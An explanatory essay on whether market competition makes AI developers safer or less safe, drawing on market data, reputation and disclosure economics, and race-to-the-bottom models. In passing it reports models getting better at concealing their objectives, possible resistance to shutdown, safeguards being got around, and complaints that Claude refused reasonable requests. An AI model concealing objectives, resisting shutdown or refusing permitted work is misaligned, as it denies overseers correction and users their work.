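# When Competition Makes AI Companies Safer and When It Makes Them Less Safe

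## What AI companies compete on, and what safety means to a buyer

AI companies compete for customers, staff and money. Their products can harm both users and people who never chose to use them. Economists, AI developers and policy researchers disagree about whether competition makes this harm more or less likely. Some expect companies to make their products safer to win customers, while others expect them to skip tests and precautions to release sooner. A third group thinks the effect depends on who pays for the damage, whether rules bind every company at once, and whether the companies fear the same disaster.

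### The rivals and their markets

At the end of 2026, the frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, which are large programs that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) lead, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, is catching up. Other companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, make open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Many more companies train no large model of their own and build products on other companies' models. Harvey and Legora, for example, sell lawyers software that reviews contracts.

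These groups overlap, and frontier developers often compete with their own customers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that business spending on frontier developers' own coding agents (programs that write software with little supervision) grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. The rest of the coding market nearly tripled over the same year, to $10 billion.

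Businesses are the most lucrative customers for AI companies. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses were spending $177 billion a year on the use of AI by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Anthropic received 55% of the spending on direct access to models, OpenAI 31%, and Google 9%, down from 21% the year before. Open models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, so a good deal of AI is provided at prices that leave its makers little money for anything, including safety.

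An investor in Anthropic has a financial interest in such figures, and other counts show a closer contest. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from American businesses on the spending platform Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Just 1% of the businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. What these buyers notice and care about will matter far more than the typical customer's preferences.

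Ordinary chat users are a separate market, and OpenAI is strongest there. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, whereas ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Gemini was drawing consumers away. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported an estimate that ChatGPT still had more than 81% of all sessions across six chatbots in September. Both could be true if many people try a second chatbot but still do most of their chatting in the first.

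The companies also want outside programmers to build on their platforms, since a business that has built agents on one company's tools has work to redo if it leaves. The ranking changes again here. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on 162 businesses that named a main platform for their agents in August. Of these, 53 named OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic. The sample is small, but it suggests that no single company is ahead on every measure.

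Competition for staff is just as sharp. Within three days in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind the design of today's language models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic. Google had paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back less than two years earlier, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. In China, doctoral interns on core projects can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* attributes such pay to what these people know: how large to make a model, how to mix its training data, and which costly experiments have already failed. A company that loses one of them to a rival therefore loses part of its lead. One headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large training run.

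All of this takes capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated that the company had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about ten times what it raised.

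Buyers in these markets choose mostly on capability and price, and they weigh any spending on safety against both. In Kharazian's records, the average price of a given amount of model output fell 21% in a single month. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that OpenAI used more flexible discounts to court customers with whom Anthropic had taken a hard line.

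### Three kinds of safety

"Safety" covers precautions that protect quite different people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption to jobs. Sorting them by victim is more useful for a question about competition, because customers will usually pay to avoid a loss of their own, but it is much less certain that they will pay to spare someone else a loss.

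Protecting the buyer is the kind of safety closest to what other industries call quality. It includes reliability (the model does not invent a court case or delete a database), security (it does not leak the customer's data), and not harming the user, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. The buyer and the user may be different people, as when an employer buys a tool for its staff, but both are on the customer's side of the sale.

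Protection of outsiders means protecting people who took no part in the sale. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent as well-documented uses of AI, though they found little systematic data on how common these are. They also report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. In many of these cases, the paying customer does the harm and would prefer weaker safeguards. Malfunctions can also harm outsiders. Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

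Safety can also mean preventing a catastrophe, such as a pandemic begun with an AI-designed pathogen or the loss of human control over a very capable system. Such an event would harm customers, bystanders and the company itself. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and conceded that its own safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added protections to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

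Some safety failures harm both the buyer and other people. If a hospital's AI system leaks patient records, the hospital loses money and reputation, and the patients lose their privacy. But a company can do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. A model that never loses a customer's file may also write effective phishing emails, and its customers might not complain.

### What a buyer can judge

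Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before purchase, as when a shopper feels the cloth of a shirt and tries it on. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after using it. They cannot judge a credence good even then. For example, a driver whose mechanic has replaced a part rarely knows whether the old one would have lasted another five years. Phillip Nelson distinguished the first two types in 1970, and others added the third. Most economists now treat the three as points on a scale, and one product can have features at several points.

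Protections for the buyer fall all along the scale. A customer can check some of them before signing, such as the contract terms on how long the seller keeps data. Buyers seem to read those terms. Mowshowitz counted data-retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for what he considered a disappointing third quarter. Everyday reliability is an experience good. A law firm that checks an AI tool's contract reviews for a month will learn roughly how often the tool makes mistakes.

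Rare failures are harder for buyers to check for. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a customer who tries it on 300 tasks has about a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Quiet data leaks are even harder to check for, because the customer may never find out that one happened.

Protection of outsiders is a credence good for nearly every buyer. A company that uses a model to answer customer emails cannot see whether the same model helped a stranger commit fraud that week, and has little reason to look. It may well notice the safeguards' drawbacks, though, when the model refuses a legitimate request. Some business customers have a stake in outsiders' safety because a scandal or lawsuit could affect them, but they tend to measure results in their own operations. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes business buyers as focusing increasingly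 on reliability, security and measurable value. In the firm's 2026 survey of 820 decision makers, the leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%).

Prevention of catastrophe is the aspect of safety that buyers are least able to judge. Customers can't learn from ordinary use whether a model would help build a weapon or resist being shut down, and after a catastrophe they may have no chance to punish the seller by buying elsewhere. Unlike a mechanic, who knows whether a part was worn out, an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the company's warning that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure whether they behave as intended. Buyers would then need someone to find out how dangerous a model is,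 as well as someone to publish the findings.

### Races, external harm and being first

A *race to the top* is competition in which each firm improves its safety because others have, or because buyers reward it. Anthropic has long argued that it can start such a race.

In a *race to the bottom*, each firm cuts safety to keep up with the others, and all of them end up worse off than if none had. As an invented example, suppose two developers each earn $10 billion if both spend three months on testing. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and earns $12 billion, while the other earns $5 billion. If both skip them, neither gets ahead, accidents put some customers off, and each earns $8 billion. Skipping pays better whatever the other firm does, because it raises earnings from $10 billion to $12 billion if the other firm tests and from $5 billion to $8 billion if it doesn't. So both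 skip, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested. Researchers have built formal models of AI development around this kind of problem.

*External harm* is harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Writers on AI policy often don't distinguish it from a race to the bottom. For example, Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) uses "race to the bottom" for a market without common standards, in which some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the consequences. But the two can occur separately. A company with no rivals may still leave outsiders unprotected because protecting them costs money. In the invented example, the two firms would have gained by agreeing to test, but if the accidents had hurt only outsiders, the firms might have gained by agreeing not to test.

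A catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company that caused it, but unusually for an external harm, the company would suffer too. How much that prospect restrains a company is debatable, because the damage could far exceed everything the company has to lose. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's legal form does take some account of outsiders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, though the duty doesn't specify how much weight each gets.

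A *first-mover advantage* is a lasting gain in market share or profit from releasing before rivals. If competitors can erase a lead in a few months, a company has little reason to skip three months of tests to get it. A company can also gain an advantage by going public first. When Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the edge that whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed first would gain in securing chips, data centres and talent.

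### Four questions that divide the positions

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers may differ for each kind of safety.

*Can buyers judge safety?* If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, being careful does not help a developer win customers. Those who trust the market say buyers can rely on reputation and outside testing instead of their own judgement. Sceptics doubt that either reveals rare or hidden dangers.

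A customer may see that one model is safer and still choose a cheaper or more capable one, especially when the safer model would mainly protect strangers.

Being first to market may matter more than being safer. Even buyers who value safety may have settled on a product by the time a more careful company releases its own. The argument that racing makes companies less safe is strongest where early leads last and testing takes a long time.

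If courts, insurers or regulators make a developer pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to be careful whether or not its customers notice. If outsiders bear the loss, even well-informed customers may choose a less careful developer.

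## The case that competition rewards safety

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can make its rivals more careful by competing with them. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he described the race to the top as an effort to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". His main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Anthropic paid a team to work on it for three or four years before it had any commercial use. By his account, the work attracted recruits, and he asked them to tell the employers they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies soon formed interpretability teams, which was what he wanted, even though Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find a new way to stand out.

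In that story, other companies changed course because they wanted staff and because, as Amodei put it, "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." Customers played no part in the change. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he made a similar claim about safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. He said rivals published their own within months of Anthropic's.

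Anthropic's founders also make a commercial argument for safety. Jack Clark, who leads the company's policy work, said in 2024 that its essential bet was that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money", as Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*. In the same article, Amodei compared the AI industry to a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory model of a race to the bottom. He wanted to change the rewards to remove the dilemma.

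The invented example of two developers deciding whether to test, in which skipping always earned more, shows how large that change must be. Suppose customers notice, and $4 billion of earnings moves from a careless developer to a careful one. A developer that skips testing while its rival tests then earns $8 billion instead of $12 billion, which is less than the $10 billion it would earn if both tested. A developer that tests while its rival skips earns $9 billion instead of $5 billion, which is more than the $8 billion it would earn if both skipped. Each developer now earns more by testing whatever the other does, so the dilemma no longer exists.

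If customers move only $2.5 billion in business, each developer does best by copying the other, so they may both test or both skip testing. A company that sets an example by testing might lead its rival to test too, provided the rival believes it will keep testing. Below $2 billion, each developer still does better by skipping, whatever the other does. The race to the top therefore depends on how much business customers will move, as well as on whether they like safety.

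Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thinks customers value safety a good deal. She told WIRED that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compared Anthropic's reports on its models' flaws to a carmaker's published crash tests. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published, she said that businesses don't want a model that hallucinates more or gives harmful answers. Because businesses dislike risk, she said, safety and sales were "100% in alignment" until recently.

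Her examples are mostly protections for the buyer, where the claim is easiest to believe. She also gave an example that points the other way. Anthropic had held back a new class of model, Mythos, because people might use it for cyberattacks, and customers said they supported cyber defence but really wanted the model. She described the conflict as one about time. The customers were asking for the model before Anthropic thought it was safe, which puts much the same pressure on the company as asking for a less safe product would.

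Some users also object to safeguards. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Dario Amodei acknowledged complaints that Claude moralised and refused reasonable requests. He attributed them to a vocal minority and thought most users cared more about things like whether the model wrote out all of their code. But a safeguard that annoys legitimate customers by refusing their requests may also stop criminals.

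The Amodei siblings expect more pressure for safety from businesses than from ordinary chat users. Dario Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that companies that sell to consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. A business that buys a tool for its staff doesn't want them addicted to it. On this view, competition for business customers is healthier than competition for attention, even when the same companies compete for both.

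Neither of them proposes to leave safety to the market. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei advocated regulation alongside the race to the top, and he told Perrigo that he hoped voluntary policies would eventually lead to binding rules. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in the same article that such policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Amodei conceded that Anthropic was under intense commercial pressure.

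### When a reputation keeps a seller honest

Clark's bet is a version of an older idea in economics, that a firm keeps its promises because it wants its customers to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but once they have used the product they tell every other buyer about it at no cost. A firm that cheats keeps one period's extra profit and then loses all its future sales of anything better than the lowest quality.

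Even if every buyer hears when a firm cheats, that is not enough to keep the firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, future sales bring in no profit, so the firm loses nothing by giving them up and it cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check for themselves, so no firm supplies anything better.

A firm will keep quality high only if its price is far enough above cost that it would lose more in future profit by cheating than it would gain. Klein and Leffler called this premium "protection money" that buyers pay so that the firm keeps its promise of quality. The premium is the firm's *reputation margin*, the profit per sale it would lose if buyers caught it cutting safety.

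Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the margin must be. If buyers always discover a product's quality after one period, the margin equals the interest rate times the cost the firm would save by dropping to the lowest quality. If they discover it only some of the time, the margin must rise in proportion. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something buyers have difficulty detecting even after a purchase. In both this working paper and its 1983 published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the premium also repays firms for what they spent building their reputations.

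Suppose a developer earns a margin of *m* dollars on each honest sale and can save *s* dollars per sale by cutting safety. Each year, buyers have a probability *q* of catching the developer cutting safety, and if they do, they never return. The developer marks down future money at a discount rate of *r*.

Cheating for a year gains *s* per sale. It also risks all later profit, and a margin of *m* a year for ever, starting next year, is worth *m*/*r* today. The expected loss is therefore *q* times *m*/*r*. Honesty pays when this loss is at least as large as the gain, which is when

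*m* ≥ *r* × *s* / *q*.

The condition is the same for a developer that plans to go on cheating until someone catches it.

If cheating saves the developer $10 and the discount rate is 10%, the developer needs a margin of only $1 when buyers are certain to catch it cheating. If buyers have a 5% chance of catching it each year, the developer needs a margin of $20, twice what it would save by cheating.

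| Invented case (saving of $10 per sale, discount rate of 10%) | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| Buyers always catch a cheat within a year | $1.00 |
| Buyers always catch a cheat, but only after three years | $3.31 |
| Buyers have a 5% chance of catching a cheat each year | $20.00 |
| The same 5% chance, and sales grow by 5% a year | $9.52 |
| The same 5% chance, but half the customers stay after a scandal | $40.00 |
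| The same 5% chance, and a 20% risk each year of losing the whole market anyway | $75.00 |

Klein and Leffler noted that a growing firm needs a smaller premium because it has more future business to lose. This favours AI companies, since few industries have grown as fast. But a company that could lose its customers to a better model next year has less reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler also showed that no premium is high enough to prevent cheating if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale. Buyers would expect the firm to cheat in that final period, so it would have no reputation to protect in the period before, and so on back to the first. AI companies have no known closing date, but one close to bankruptcy would have a similar reason to cut corners.

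Price competition shrinks the large profit margin that firms need if they are to provide safety that buyers can hardly observe. This conflict does not arise in Klein and Leffler's model, because buyers know what high quality costs to produce. They won't buy from a firm selling below the quality-assuring price, because they see that it would have nothing to lose by cheating. Firms instead compete for the profit by spending on brands, shopfronts and advertising.

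Buyers of AI lack this knowledge. When the price of model output falls by a fifth in a month, as it did in Kharazian's records, a customer cannot easily tell how much of the fall came from more efficient computing and how much from shorter testing. Kahn reported in late 2025 that rival models were much cheaper than Claude and that some Chinese companies gave away powerful models. He found that most businesses would still pay more for a slight gain in accuracy, but might stop as the gap between models narrowed. If they stopped, a safety-minded company would have less profit margin to lose.

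Money a company has already spent can also discourage it from cheating its customers. Klein and Leffler compared investment in a brand to collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats. This works only for assets that lose their value when customers leave. A trained model is a fairly good example, because its owner may struggle to sell it once people distrust it. Computer chips hold their value better, since another company can rent them. The huge sums that AI developers have committed to computing power are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they might seem.

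Later work supports both sides. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. A seller that sets its quality permanently will choose a lower level than it would if buyers had perfect information. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after use. In that model, better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

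This argument assumes that buyers leave when they learn that a model is unsafe. A customer has an obvious reason to leave if the model leaks their own files, but may renew the contract even after learning that it helped a fraudster rob a stranger. In the invented example, the needed margin doubles when half the customers stay after a scandal, and no margin is large enough when all of them stay. Better information can't solve this problem, because these buyers already know about the harm and lack a reason to act on it.

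The theory also suggests that rules can make reputation more effective. Shapiro showed that a higher legal minimum for quality lowers the premium buyers must pay for anything better, because sellers save less by cheating. If a rule reduced the possible saving from $10 to $5, the developer that buyers catch 5% of the time would need a margin of $10 instead of $20. But the rule would also remove a cheaper product that some buyers would have preferred.

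### Why careful firms publish their results

A developer can publish its test results instead of waiting for customers to discover how safe its model is. In theory, this forces its rivals to publish theirs. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument separately in 1981.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its score at no cost. Buyers know that every developer has a score, but they see only the scores that are published. If all five stay silent, buyers treat each as a 3, the average. The developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Buyers then treat each of the remaining three as a 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. The silent average falls to 1.5, which gives the developer with 2 a reason to publish. Only the developer with 1 is left, so buyers can infer its score even if it stays silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

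If it worked for AI, nobody would have to require disclosure, and a developer that improved its safety could be sure buyers would hear about the improvement. Amodei's remark about not wanting to look irresponsible relies on similar logic, since a company that says nothing about interpretability looks worse once its rivals start talking about it.

Unravelling can stop early, however, if buyers think that a silent developer may not have run the tests. Suppose each of the five developers has an even chance of having no score to show. Buyers then estimate a silent developer's quality at about 2.6, because many silent developers are untested and, on average, of middling quality. Developers with scores of 3 or more still publish, but those with scores of 1 or 2 can stay silent because buyers can't tell them from untested developers. This is a serious problem for the most severe dangers of AI, which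 developers themselves may be unable to measure.

Buyers must also be able to believe what developers disclose. A developer that chooses its own tests can publish only the ones its model passes, and if others use different tests, buyers cannot compare the results. A false score would need to bring some penalty, from a court or from lost future sales, and that depends on someone catching it. A small company might also disclose nothing because it cannot afford an evaluation that buyers would trust.

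Talking about safety can even put buyers off. Anthropic's emphasis on risk has somewhat reassured business customers, but Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's constant warnings might contribute to public distrust of the industry. It drew a comparison with airlines, which found that talk of safety frightened their customers. If one developer's report on a dangerous flaw makes people wary of every chatbot, its rivals lose sales too, so all of them might prefer to keep quiet.

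Even full and honest disclosure changes little if buyers do not care about what is disclosed. A developer with a poor record of protecting people other than its customers can omit that record, and a customer who wants faster contract reviews will have no reason to penalize the developer for the omission.

### What rivalry adds

Klein, Leffler and Shapiro explain why a firm might keep its promises, but they do not show that stronger competition makes it more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines whether it does, for firms that buy an AI model and build their own products on it.

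The paper's example is a group of travel agencies that use the same company's model to answer customers. The chatbot cuts costs, but it occasionally gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined. The model's provider can reduce such accidents for every agency by paying for more safety training, and each agency can also pay for training that helps only itself.

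In the model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using its AI model. Each firm then adds whatever extra training it wants, and finally the firms decide how much to sell. More training always reduces accidents, but each addition helps less than the one before.

Tsoy compares the outcome with a *joint-profit benchmark*, the safety spending that would maximize the combined profit of the provider and all the firms. In this benchmark, they still compete for customers but coordinate their fees and safety spending. The comparison isolates what the firms do because they are rivals.

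The result depends on two numbers. One is the number of firms, *N*. The other is γ (gamma), which measures how similar their products are, from close to 0 for products that hardly compete to close to 1 for near-perfect substitutes. A firm that chooses its own safety level gives the cost of its accidents more weight than the benchmark does, by a factor of

(2 + γ(*N* − 2)) / (2 − γ).

For five firms with γ = 0.8, the factor is 4.4 divided by 1.2, or about 3.67. It exceeds 1 because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. For every $3.67 the firm gains by reducing its accident costs, its rivals lose $2.67. The industry gains only $1, so firms that coordinated would spend less on safety.

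A weight 3.67 times as large does not produce 3.67 times as much safety, because of the diminishing returns to training. A firm's best total amount of training, counting what the provider has already done, is

(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here *A* is the weight on accident costs, *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of training, and β (beta) is how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the accident costs, and the safety level rises with the square root of the weight. The five firms then reach about 1.9 times the benchmark level if their own choices, rather than the provider's, determine the total.

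The clearest theoretical support for the claim that rivalry itself promotes safety comes from a case in which firms bear the cost of their own accidents and competition makes that cost matter more to them. This argument does not rely on good intentions or on customers who care about strangers.

Adding competitors can make products less safe. With γ at 0.8 and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm's safety level is about 20% lower with five firms than with two, and about 38% lower with ten. Each firm sells less when it has more rivals, so avoiding accidents saves it less money in total, while the training costs as much as before. The firms stay above the benchmark only because the benchmark falls faster. With five firms, safety falls as their products become more alike, until γ reaches about 0.82, and then rises.

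Enough firms can reverse the decline, because a provider with more customers has more to gain from training that helps them all. Sometimes the provider does so much that the firms add nothing of their own. But it may still do too little, because it bears no accident costs directly and gains from safety only through its fees, which bargaining keeps below the full benefit to the firms. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each bargains alone. The provider invests more when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay per unit of text, because per-unit charges discourage them from using the model.

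In an extension of the model, shifting existing legal liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, which rise to cover it. Adding new liability encourages safety by making each accident more expensive, but also discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the cost.

The most important limit for a dispute about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is that the main model has only one provider, and the rivals are the travel agencies. Tsoy discusses a market with several providers in an appendix and argues that, as long as switching is difficult, competition between them would lower their fees and leave their safety spending unchanged. So even under Tsoy's assumptions, rivalry between frontier developers does not make their AI models safer. It might do so in other ways, such as through the competition for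 staff that Amodei describes, but the 3.67 figure is not evidence for them.

The model also leaves out the race to release first. In the model, safety training costs money but takes no time, and it never makes the product less useful. Tsoy assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of the market, but concedes that this may not hold in fast-changing industries.

Finally, the paper covers only ordinary errors whose frequency falls predictably with more training, not catastrophes. The firms care about accidents because they pay for them. If the harm falls on strangers who cannot sue and whom customers do not care about, *b* is zero, and the formula gives firms no reason to spend anything on preventing it, however many rivals they have.

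## The case that competition erodes safety

People who expect competition to make AI less safe start from the fact that careful work takes time, which Tsoy's model leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious one. Several researchers have modeled when this threat is strong enough to make companies take risks they would rather avoid.

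### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the argument mathematically, with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

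The outcome depends on two other numbers. One is μ (mu), the highest capability a team can have. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and when it is small, a weaker team can easily overtake a stronger one by cutting safety. The other is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Companies' enmity would be high in a market where the winner takes nearly all the profit.

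Suppose no team knows how capable it or any rival is. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because it matters who won only if the AI works. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

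*s* = μ / (*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Doubling the number of teams halves *s*. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from the extra danger in its own project. But cutting safety still improves its chances as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

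| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, so a close race produces a dangerous winner. The AI industry is probably closest to this case, since any company can try out its rivals' released models.

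Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Since enmity depends on how much the winner gets, sharing the winnings should make the race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose each firm pledges two thirds and values a dollar donated by any firm half as much as a dollar it keeps. By their formula, enmity falls by half. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

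The teams choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model therefore cannot represent rivals who watch each other and might slow down together.

### More firms with the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe if it wins. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

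To see why, suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals cannot improve its chance by going faster. If one of two equal firms goes 1% faster, its chance rises by about 0.5% in relative terms. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance rises by about 0.9%. The relative gain is larger with ten firms because the firm's rivals start with a larger share of the total chance of winning, and the gain comes from their share.

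In the model, winning the race has a positive expected value for the winner until the number of firms passes a critical threshold. Beyond that, the expected value is negative, but the firms still race.

In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins the race. The winner expects to lose $20 billion, which is 40% of $100 billion minus 60% of $100 billion. A firm that loses the race faces the same risk without the prize, so it expects to lose $60 billion. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be the one that does. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, the winner would expect to gain $20 billion, so the critical number in this example is the number of firms at which crowding pushes the chance above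 50%.

Firms that will suffer from a catastrophe in any case "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. This reasoning could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that slowed every firm would spare each one a race it doesn't want. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models a similar race between governments to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in a technology whose dangers they acknowledge.

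Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely, because the winner has something valuable to protect and a better-funded firm can work on safety as well as speed. They make a catastrophe more likely when there are many firms. The probable reason is that these firms race only because their rivals do, and more resources for everyone make the rivals faster.

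A limit on each company's computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few companies. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the reverse of ordinary competition policy. To follow that advice safely, a government would need to know whether its industry had more or fewer companies than the critical number.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a related model in which each additional lab brings its own computing power. Gan started from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose that speed, spending half their computing power on making AI more capable. Two labs would spend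 11% of their computing power this way, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 53%. Four would spend the maximum of 95%, and the chance would rise to 81%.

These percentages depend on the scenario's guesses, and Gan presents them as illustrations, but they are more useful when compared. If three labs compete but arriving early improves the odds of winning only half as much, the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%, slightly lower than with two labs and the original advantage. How much a company gains by being first can matter as much as the number of companies.

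The two models differ on whether one careful company can slow the others, as Dario Amodei hopes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model with three labs, a small act of restraint by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what a lab is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight times.

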